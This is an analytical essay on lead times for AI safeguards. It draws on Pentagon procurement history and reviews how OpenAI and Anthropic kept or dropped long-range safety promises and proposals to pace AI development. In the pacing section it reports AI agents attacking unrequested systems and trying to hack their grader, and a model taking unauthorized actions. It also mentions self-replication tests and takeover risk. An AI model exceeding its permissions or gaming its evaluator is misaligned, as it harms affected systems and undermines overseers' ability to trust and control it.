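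An officer who thinks of a new program in December 2026 gets the money in early 2029, no sooner than a civilian official would. But each Pentagon budget comes with a five-year spending plan, and Congress gives the Pentagon three years to commit most procurement money and five years to commit money for ships. Program managers can therefore plan purchases that an office with one-year money could not. In March 2024, a commission that Congress set up to study the Pentagon's budgeting system still found it too slow and recommended replacing it.

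Development comes next, and the Pentagon's major programs now expect it to take just over 12 years on average from program start to first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The 43 programs that have already reached that point took about 11 years, so a weapon reaching troops this year typically began around 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The 12-year figure is probably too low. It leaves out six programs that are still working out a new date, and GAO expects the average to rise because others are delaying tests without changing their official delivery dates.

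GAO blames much of this on what it calls linear development. The Pentagon fixes the requirements first, then designs, tests and builds in sequence, so a program can spend a decade meeting requirements that have gone out of date. Since 2018 the largest programs have also had a faster route, which is supposed to deliver in five years. Of the 40 programs GAO followed on this route, 18 began with technologies not yet shown to work in realistic conditions. Most of those 18 that are still on the route have not finished developing the technologies. The F-15EX fighter, an update of a plane from the 1970s, started with proven technology and reached full production within five years.

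### Paying early for submarines

Congress normally provides the full price of a ship in the year the Navy orders it. Nuclear submarines are an exception because their reactor components take years to make, and the shipyard would otherwise stand idle waiting for them. Through a process called advance procurement, Congress usually releases part of the money for each Virginia-class attack submarine two years early, so the Navy can order the reactor plant and other long-lead items. The decision whether to buy the submarine still comes later.

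A second tool, the multi-year contract, covers several years of purchases at once. In April 2014 the Navy signed one for ten Virginia-class submarines, two a year for five years, at $17.6 billion. The shipyards could buy material in bulk and keep their welders on the payroll, and the Navy said it was getting ten boats for the price of nine. Congress still had to approve the money each year. If Congress had stopped funding the contract, the government would have owed the shipbuilder a cancellation fee, and this made the promise credible enough for suppliers to invest.

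The law allows such contracts only if the purchase saves money and both the need for it and the design are stable. A shipyard that buys steel for ten hulls loses a lot of money if the Navy changes the hull's shape after the third.

The first of the ten boats, the USS Vermont, joined the fleet in April 2020, eight years after the first funding for its components. The contract lowered the price but didn't produce boats on schedule. The Navy has been ordering two Virginia-class submarines a year, but since 2022 the two shipyards have completed about 1.2 a year because they and their suppliers lack workers. The Navy also started paying for parts of the larger Columbia-class missile submarine years before it ordered the first boat in 2021. GAO reports that this boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. The causes include late turbine generators and a late bow section, which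 held up a ship whose other parts were ready.

### Buying too early and storing too little

The F-35 fighter is a well-known case of buying too early. The Pentagon signed the first production contracts in 2007, when flight tests had barely begun, because it wanted the planes quickly and expected computer modeling to catch most of the problems. The tests lasted until 2018, and by then the manufacturer had delivered more than 280 aircraft. As the tests turned up cracks and other faults, the Pentagon had to pay to repair planes it already owned. In 2013 the program office expected this rework to cost about $1.7 billion on the first ten annual orders. Frank Kendall, while he was the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice".

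The F-35 program made a similar mistake a decade later when it put a new computer into the planes before the software was ready. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year while finished aircraft sat parked.

The Navy's new frigate failed the same way. The shipyard started construction before the design was complete and then had to keep changing the design. In November 2025 the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions that do not meet soldiers' needs, and GAO says the headsets will go into storage.

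Buying too little can be as bad as buying too much. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American factories made about 14,000 standard 155-millimeter artillery shells a month. Ukrainian gunners at times fired around 6,000 a day, so a month of American production would have lasted them less than three days. The Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but had reached about 40,000 by that summer. Manufacturing capacity limited output more than money did. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986, and a new plant in Kentucky, which the Army ordered in November 2024, will not produce any until about 2028.

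Production of the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, was in worse shape. The Pentagon had bought none for about 18 years, and some of the missile's electronic parts were no longer available, so the manufacturer had to redesign them before it could make more. Existing stockpiles had hidden how little production capacity remained. The manufacturer's chief executive said in December 2022 that Ukraine had used 13 years' worth of Stinger production in ten months.

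Committing too early and committing too late have different consequences. Early F-35s were expensive to fix, but they flew. In the spring of 2022, no buyer could get a Stinger that had not already been built, whatever the price.

### An armored truck in months

The Pentagon can field new equipment quickly. By 2004, roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, and their flat-bottomed vehicles gave little protection. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected trucks (MRAPs) gave much more because their V-shaped hulls deflect blasts to the sides. The Pentagon signed contracts with several manufacturers in January 2007, and in May the defense secretary, Robert Gates, made MRAPs the department's top priority. About 1,500 were in Iraq by the end of that year, and roughly 10,000 were in Iraq and Afghanistan a year later.

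This was possible partly because South African engineers had worked out the hull design in the 1970s and companies could build the trucks from existing engines and axles. The Pentagon also kept the list of requirements short, bought from several companies at once, and gave them first claim on scarce armor steel. It tested the trucks while factories were producing them. The F-35 program made the same mistake, but it did less harm here because a truck is much simpler and there is less to learn from testing a known design.

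Buying the vehicles so quickly caused problems. The many different models made repairs and training harder, and the heavy trucks did badly on Afghan mountain tracks, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter version in 2009. In all, it bought about 27,000 vehicles for roughly $45 billion, and later scrapped or gave away thousands of them.

However, deciding to buy the vehicles took longer than making the first 1,500. Marine commanders in Iraq had sent an urgent request for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005, almost two years before the contracts, and officials at home let it lapse.

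### What carries over to AI safety

AI companies can plan years ahead. OpenAI has contracted for computing power until about 2032, but its safety framework sets no date for the safeguards it will need at its highest danger level. Anthropic, the only company with dated safety goals, has none later than July 2027. Companies probably plan further ahead for computing power than for safety because of who bears the losses from delay. A year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data center over half a billion dollars, while a late safeguard mostly harms other people.

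Another, more innocent reason is that electricity and chips keep much of their value when a forecast turns out wrong, because other customers will take them. A detection system for one company's models has no other buyer. By that argument, the safeguards most like power contracts are those that would be useful even if the forecast were wrong, such as secure buildings, which can host ordinary work until someone needs the security.

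For those, companies could copy the slot reservation almost unchanged. They could hold places with the makers of specialized security equipment, or book time with outside evaluators and laboratories before they have a model to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secure facility costs $1 billion and that a $50 million deposit gets it finished a year earlier. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the company will need the facility that early, the deposit pays for itself if a year's delay would cost at least $500 million. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's model gives about that figure for a single late data center. The deposit is worthwhile on this reasoning only if the company counts the harm to others, or if a regulator or insurer makes it do so.

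Such options could cause the same problem as the grid queue. When a place in line is nearly free, people reserve far more than they will use and everyone waits longer. Evaluators with experience of dangerous capabilities are scarce, and a few large labs could book most of them at little cost. A deposit large enough to matter, like the ones grid operators now require, would discourage labs from booking more than they will use.

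The practice of designing in security before construction also applies to AI data centers. Companies are now choosing sites and signing 20-year power contracts for data centers that may one day hold far more dangerous models, and shielding and separate networks are much easier to include from the start. The F-35 and the frigate show the problems with leaving a basic feature until later, but also the danger of starting before the design has settled. Companies could sensibly fix early the few features that are hard to change, such as walls, cable routes and the distance from public roads, and leave filters and monitoring software until they know what they have to stop.

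The analogy with turbine lead times fails for research, because GE Vernova can quote a 2031 delivery date for a turbine only after having built thousands of them, and no one has yet built a reliable detector of deception in AI models. The Pentagon's record is a fair guide to what happens when a schedule depends on something nobody has built before. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on new control software for its GPS satellites, and software engineering is better understood than alignment. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended canceling the project.

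GAO advises starting a weapons program only with proven technology and developing the unproven parts separately until they work. An AI company could follow the same rule by basing its promised safeguards on existing methods, funding research alongside, and adding the results when they arrive. Google did this with its reactors. But for models much more capable than today's, there may be no proven method to fall back on. The Pentagon can keep flying an old plane while it waits for a new one. The equivalent for an AI company would be to keep using its older models and hold back the newer ones.

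Some of the lead time in AI safety is procedure, as it was in the grid queue and for SunZia, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. One could find out by comparing how long the same job takes under different rules, as one can with Texas and PJM. If one lab vets an engineer in six weeks and another takes six months, the difference is probably procedural. A company could also run the whole process once on something small, such as moving a minor project into an isolated facility, and time each step. The Marines' 2005 request suggests paying particular attention to the first step, getting approval from someone with enough authority.

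A gas turbine ordered today arrives in about 2031, and a weapons program that starts today might deliver around 2039, but several forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, hardly anything with a five-year lead time will be ready by then, however well a company manages its options. Its best choices will be partial measures that take a year or less, comparable to the IEA's sensors and flexible connections. These might include limiting how fast data can leave a server, giving fewer people access to the weights, or restricting a model to customers the company has checked. If the forecasts are five years too early, a company that has taken only those measures will have wasted time it could have used to build something better.

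## What happened to earlier long-range safety promises

A company that starts on a five-year safeguard now has to keep its promise until 2031. AI companies have made a few long-range safety promises since 2023, and enough time has passed to check how most of them turned out.

### OpenAI's four-year team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years, but the team lasted ten months. Its leaders, OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

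*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power. About six people who knew the team's work, all speaking anonymously, told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

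OpenAI's promise did not set yearly amounts. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a trickle for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team. OpenAI set its actual computing budget every quarter, and because the promise included no quarterly figures, the team had little basis for arguing that it was owed more in the current quarter.

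OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, even if OpenAI had delivered all of it, its share of the company's total would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total had tripled every year (a hypothetical rate), the pledged amount would have been less than 1 percent of it by July 2026.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the chip shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody influential enough to win it chips. Another source said the shortage went back to the beginning. In either case, the team would get the promised chips only if it could argue for them successfully each quarter.

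The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. After the team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a safety approach that relied much more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI's planning horizon had shortened from four years to about one model generation.

### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2026

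Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, did not specify protections for distant danger levels, but it made two promises about future models. Anthropic would write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, and it would pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. In a submission that year, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, treated the pause commitment as a costly signal that the company was serious.

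Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than two and a half years. Anthropic kept a log of the changes and its reasons:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold buffer and doubled the time between tests to six months | The science could not support a precise buffer, and frequent testing left no time to improve the tests |
| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
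| May 2025 | Narrowed ASL-3 security to leave out sophisticated insiders | For the weapons risks in question, jailbreaks matter more than theft |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pause and turned the hardest safeguards into advice for the industry | One company cannot keep the total risk low by itself |

Anthropic made the March 2025 change about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3, which is roughly when the promise would have come due. It had kept part of the promise, because the same revision described several dangerous capabilities beyond those ASL-3 covers, including significant help for a state's weapons program and two degrees of automated AI research. But GovAI points out that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 protections that were supposed to go with them.

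Anthropic gradually loosened its promise to pause. The 2023 version of the promise allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, provided it admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act. It also removed its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the removal worrying because no other company had mentioned that step.

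In May 2025, Anthropic still described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, it had dropped that commitment without ever having had to act on it, so nobody can know whether it would have kept its word. It did hold back new models in November 2026, when no such pledge was in force.

### The Seoul deadline

The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in February 2025, so at least seven signatories had a framework or a draft by the end of that month. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members all have frameworks, later counted more than a dozen, close to METR's count.

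xAI's document was a draft. It applied only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and Collman and colleagues noted that xAI planned to replace it within three months. The replacement came in August, about three months late.

The Seoul deadline probably prompted the large companies to publish, since four frameworks came out in the final month. The promise was also easy to keep. Publishing a document takes little work, the deadline was nine months away, and anyone could check whether a company had met it. The contents of the documents varied a great deal. Some have no capability thresholds, so a company could meet the deadline without committing to act at any particular level of danger.

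### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped the policy would push it to build safeguards and lead competitors to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. By the time models reached the hardest levels, it had hoped governments would be helping with protections that one company could not manage alone.

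Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had been met. It had built ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks within months of its own (eight months in Google DeepMind's case). The other two hopes had not been met, for three reasons.

Anthropic's models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, as Claude Opus 4 had when the company activated ASL-3. Because Anthropic was itself unsure, it had a weak case for asking everyone else to act. The Federation of American Scientists had already warned in 2024 that reasonable people would disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk.

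Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic wrote that policymakers had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

The last reason was that Anthropic could not build the strongest safeguards, such as SL5 security, on its own. It could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

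GovAI also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid bad news. If declaring a threshold crossed would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause, a company will look hard for evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met in November 2026, less than nine months after it removed the automatic consequences. This is what we would expect if GovAI is right, but one case can't show that the change made the company more candid.

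### Honesty and reliance

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new policy at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which in its view would give less careful developers the lead. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the pledge openly, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

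They still saw a real loss, because if Anthropic reports that a model's risk is unacceptable and releases it anyway, the public will react less than it would to a pause. They also wanted Anthropic to promise a minimum level of staff or spending for its roadmap goals. The Superalignment case suggests that such a promise would need quarterly figures and an outside party to check them.

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic should not have stuck to the old policy only because it had promised to. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to break the pledge. But he objected that people had relied on the promise and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust.

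He offers good evidence that some Anthropic staff encouraged that trust. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic online that the policy's conditions for pausing were very clear, and scolded the critic for not having read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that he had never said they would not change.

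The account of the private conversations relies on the memory of someone who was already skeptical of Anthropic, but the pause commitment is on the public record, and Anthropic printed it in bold in 2023. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it broke no rule, but readers of that document could reasonably have believed that it would pause.

Habryka thinks both sides are right. He thinks Anthropic was correct to drop the old policy, which was unworkable and should never have been published, but should also answer for breaking its word. That seems fair, because an honest revision can fix the policy without restoring trust, and people have less reason to believe the company's next promise. The argument was still going in October 2026. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin had included the rewrite in a list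 of nine complaints about the company. Amodei answered that Anthropic had needed the flexibility, and pointed to things it had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as using strict biological filters and delaying the release of its Mythos model.

### The case for short horizons

Given this record, a company might reasonably promise only what it will do for its next model. There are three arguments for this approach, and each has a serious counterargument.

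Safety specifications written early are often wrong. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Scientists can study the germs in the highest biosafety level before deciding how to contain them, but nobody could study an ASL-4 model in 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic's early autonomy test set the ASL-3 trigger at a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks related to a model copying itself and surviving in the real world. A year later, it decided that a model with those abilities would not need ASL-3 protection. If it had also built ASL-4 protections to a 2023 design, it would probably have wasted a lot of money. The Frontier Model Forum says one strength of if-then commitments is that they avoid investing in safeguards too early.

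But Anthropic's mistakes were mostly about how to measure a model, and it could correct those by rewriting a few pages. Its 2023 description of what ASL-3 had to achieve held up much better. It called for security that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to defeat, strong barriers to misuse, and attacks by expert testers before release. Anthropic eventually built something close to that. One example is thin evidence, but it suggests that a company can say early on which attackers a safeguard must stop and leave the tests until later. A company can also learn from a partly wrong draft which parts will take years to obtain.

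Collman and colleagues at MIRI raised a more fundamental objection in a 2025 review of five frameworks. They argued that the companies assume, without showing why, that they can produce working safeguards for complex AI agents within months or years. None of the five frameworks gave a probability that its safeguards would fail or specified how much remaining risk the company would accept. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small.

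A company that builds toward a danger level before defining its safeguards is betting that it can define them in time. In 2023, Anthropic admitted that it didn't yet know what safeguards such a level would need, but it limited the bet by promising to define the level before reaching it and to stop if it wasn't ready. It withdrew the first promise in March 2025 and the second in February 2026, and the safeguards for its most advanced threshold are still largely undefined.

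MIRI proposes instead that companies publish risk estimates, even rough ones, and stop development when the estimates are too high. Its researchers point out that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But NASA has decades of launch data, and an estimate for a kind of AI nobody has built would be close to a guess. Collman and colleagues accept this, but argue that a guess of 20 percent still leads to different decisions than a guess of 0.2 percent. They also expect superintelligence to end in disaster unless the field's understanding improves enormously. Their confidence that an honest estimate would stop development probably depends on that belief, though their criticism of the frameworks doesn't.

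Another argument for short horizons is that a company that has made fewer detailed promises has less reason to quietly evade them. A company that is about to miss a requirement will be tempted to rewrite it, as Anthropic did eight days before it activated ASL-3. Or it can leave the requirement alone and skew its own assessment of the model, which is worse because nobody outside the company can see it.

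However, detailed promises also make revisions visible. Anyone can read about the May 2025 change, because Anthropic had written down the old requirement and logged the new one. Kahn needed about six anonymous employees, some of them afraid for their jobs or their shares, to find out what had become of OpenAI's vaguer promise. The better remedy for quiet revision is to require earlier public notice. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect. If it had to publish any weakening three months earlier, critics could object while the old rule still applied. To guard against skewed assessments, a company can let someone else take the measurements, as Anthropic partly did with METR.

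Lastly, a unilateral promise binds only careful companies, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause. The Federation of American Scientists compared AI with climate change, where no single company's emissions cause sea levels to rise and one company's restraint does little to stop it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how governments would behave and was trying to work out which firm commitments still had leverage.

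This is a weak argument against promising to prepare, since a lab loses almost no ground to its rivals by designing its next security upgrade in advance. California, New York and the European Union all drew on the careful companies' early frameworks when they wrote their rules. But those rules don't specify which safeguards labs must use, so the companies' promises spread much less than Anthropic had hoped.

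A company can also make its promise depend on what others do, if it says so at the start. GovAI explains that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards that the company could lower if competitors had none, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs. Because the new policy defaults to weaker safeguards, they will stay that way if every company waits for the others to act first.

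Judging risk by comparison has another weakness, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose three companies each accept being 10% riskier than the riskiest of the others. After each has adjusted once, in turn, the riskiest is about a third riskier than any of them was at the start, although each step looked small.

### Which promises lasted

| Promise | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
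| A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power for Superalignment | July 2023 | OpenAI never delivered it |
| ASL-3 safeguards | September 2023 | Active since May 2025, with narrower security |
| A named officer responsible for Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | Still in place |
| Tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in March 2025 |
| A pause if safeguards are not ready | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
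| A published framework by February 2025 | May 2024 | At least seven signatories met it |

Companies maintained their processes, published what they had promised to publish, and built the safeguards for the next step. They did not keep their promises about distant capability levels, shares of resources, or stopping unilaterally. The processes also changed. Anthropic extended its three-month testing limit to six months, for example, but outsiders could follow its changes.

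How much a company had to give up is a better explanation for which promises survived than how far ahead the promises looked. Superalignment had a distant deadline, but OpenAI was already falling short in the first few quarters, so the distance did not break the promise. The surviving promises mostly required little, and none required a company to give up a large share of its chips or its competitive position. ASL-3 is a partial exception, because the filters needed about a quarter more computing power and annoyed some customers.

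The sample is also tiny. It covers two companies and one international agreement, and four of the six promises in the table come from a single document. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes its changes. A company that never wrote down a distant promise, or that keeps no log of changes, can't be shown here to have broken one, so the table may make the most open company look the least reliable.

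The table also has no example of the kind of promise that lead times call for, which would split a distant safeguard into dated steps, fund each step, and have an outsider check each one. Anthropic's roadmap has dates, but they aren't binding. Nobody has tried the full version yet, so we can't tell from these cases whether a company would stick to it.

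## Slowing capability work until safeguards are ready

A company that would not otherwise finish a safeguard before its models cross a capability threshold can deliberately slow capability development so that safety work can keep up. This pacing changes the calculation of when to start work on a safeguard, because the company partly chooses how much time is left before the threshold instead of only forecasting it.

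The hypothetical security upgrade needs 2 months for the decision and 18 months of work. In this example, the company's models would cross the threshold in month 9 at full speed. If the company cut capability progress to 45 percent of its normal speed today, its models would reach the threshold in month 20, just as the upgrade was finished. It could also continue at full speed for 9 months and then pause capability work for 11.

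A company that plans to stop only when its models are about to reach a capability threshold doesn't need to forecast when that will happen. If the threshold turns out to be three years away, the upgraded safeguards will be ready long before then and the company never has to stop. But it has to notice in time that its models are close, and tests often show this late. Slowing down from the start leaves more room for a late test result, but it delays the company's work even if the threshold was never near.

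Either way, the company must hold back for as long as the safety work takes, which nobody can predict for alignment research.

Pacing is broader than a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as speeding up or slowing down AI development depending on how well security and institutions are coping. He considers a full pause a blunder, because developers might resume in a worse position. He also thinks the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice, though several people have since tried.

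### Amodei's two essays

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

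He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

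Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models could not yet deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. Current models do show these problems. He thought the risk would fall greatly if the industry had "even an extra year or two" to spend on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

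In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei discussed two ways to pace the frontier. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until their developers have matching safeguards. Amodei is open to both but prefers blocking, because it rewards companies for building safer models. He suggested that Congress could empower CAISI, the government's small testing center, to decide when a pause is needed.

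A law that blocks training until safeguards are ready is an if-then commitment that applies to everyone. Within the United States, it would remove Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, though CAISI would need a much larger budget to enforce it.

The speed limit would require a company to wait after training a new model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), which cites Reuters.

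### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published its own proposals in August. Gan lists four, with the group's example numbers:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power going to customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research.
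- A lag of nine months before a company may use a model for AI research.
- A cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors doing the estimating.

The lag is the same kind of rule as Amodei's waiting period, so the numbers are easy to compare. The last column of the table assumes that METR time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and that companies release improvements smoothly.

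| Wait before a model may help with AI research | Proposed by | Newest model's time horizon, compared with that of the model doing the research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 1.1 times as long |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for a law | 1.5 to 1.8 times as long |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 5.7 times as long |

Two weeks is enough time to look for serious faults in a new model before using it to develop its successor, but a delay that short barely slows research. A nine-month delay would slow research considerably, especially when progress is fast.

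### What Anthropic has held back

Some AI developers have already slowed capability work. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some training over similar concerns.

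The measures in Amodei's November essay were not a response to an incident. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Press reports mixed up three separate measures:

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | At least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
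| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve; no date |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |

Johnson's article treats the pretraining pause and the release pause as one six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. Amodei's essay applies the six weeks only to pretraining, as shown in the paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eadicicco correctly reports that general release was paused, but that pause began before the essay appeared, since Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused" releases. Customers can still use the models they already had.

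Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that train and run its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That is about four times as many people as remained on OpenAI's Superalignment team when it closed. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic.

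Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is short compared with the lead times of safeguards such as SL5 security, which might take two to four years. The delay could help Anthropic finish improvements that were nearly ready. Amodei said he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January, but he did not publish the standard for ending it.

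Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably speak up about a false claim this public, and that moving so many researchers is expensive in any case. Outsiders can't settle the question, but the embedded evaluators should be able to, if Anthropic lets them publish the answer. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests investors were not worried, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

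Anthropic's existing proposals for governments aim to stop companies from deploying dangerous models. In October, it wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor." It has set a goal to publish a framework for controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to, so it could meet the goal without proposing any limit.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

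Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out what a regulator can promise if it wants to limit the danger and keep a rival from catching up. In his model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The period he studies runs from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control.

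The regulator makes two promises. It caps the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent a month for three leading companies together, or 1.6 percent each. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, on the assumption that a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore take at most 30 months. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on some short arithmetic:

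1. Without any safety research, the final model would be so dangerous that catastrophe would follow after about 11 days on average. That is 57 times the level the cap allows.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the danger about 5.8 times. (Five halvings reduce it 32-fold and six reduce it 64-fold.)
3. If the lab spends all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
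4. That fits within 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it doesn't fit, and no plan can keep both promises.

More computing power doesn't help much with the third step. In Gan's scenario, a lab that raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 percent to 100 percent learns only 2.7 times as fast, because some learning needs no extra computing power and the rest has diminishing returns.

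A real lab can't spend the whole period on safety research, because it also has to build the final model. Gan proposes that the lab do only safety research for up to a year, then follow the development path it would have followed anyway. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the lab can follow the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for more safety research or for serving customers.

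| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety work first, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the assumed value | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work first, then a mix of safety research and customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

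The large fall from 75 percent to 8 percent is calculated from judgments. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the rival's year from the AI Futures Project. He derived the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a cap on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of losing control of AI.

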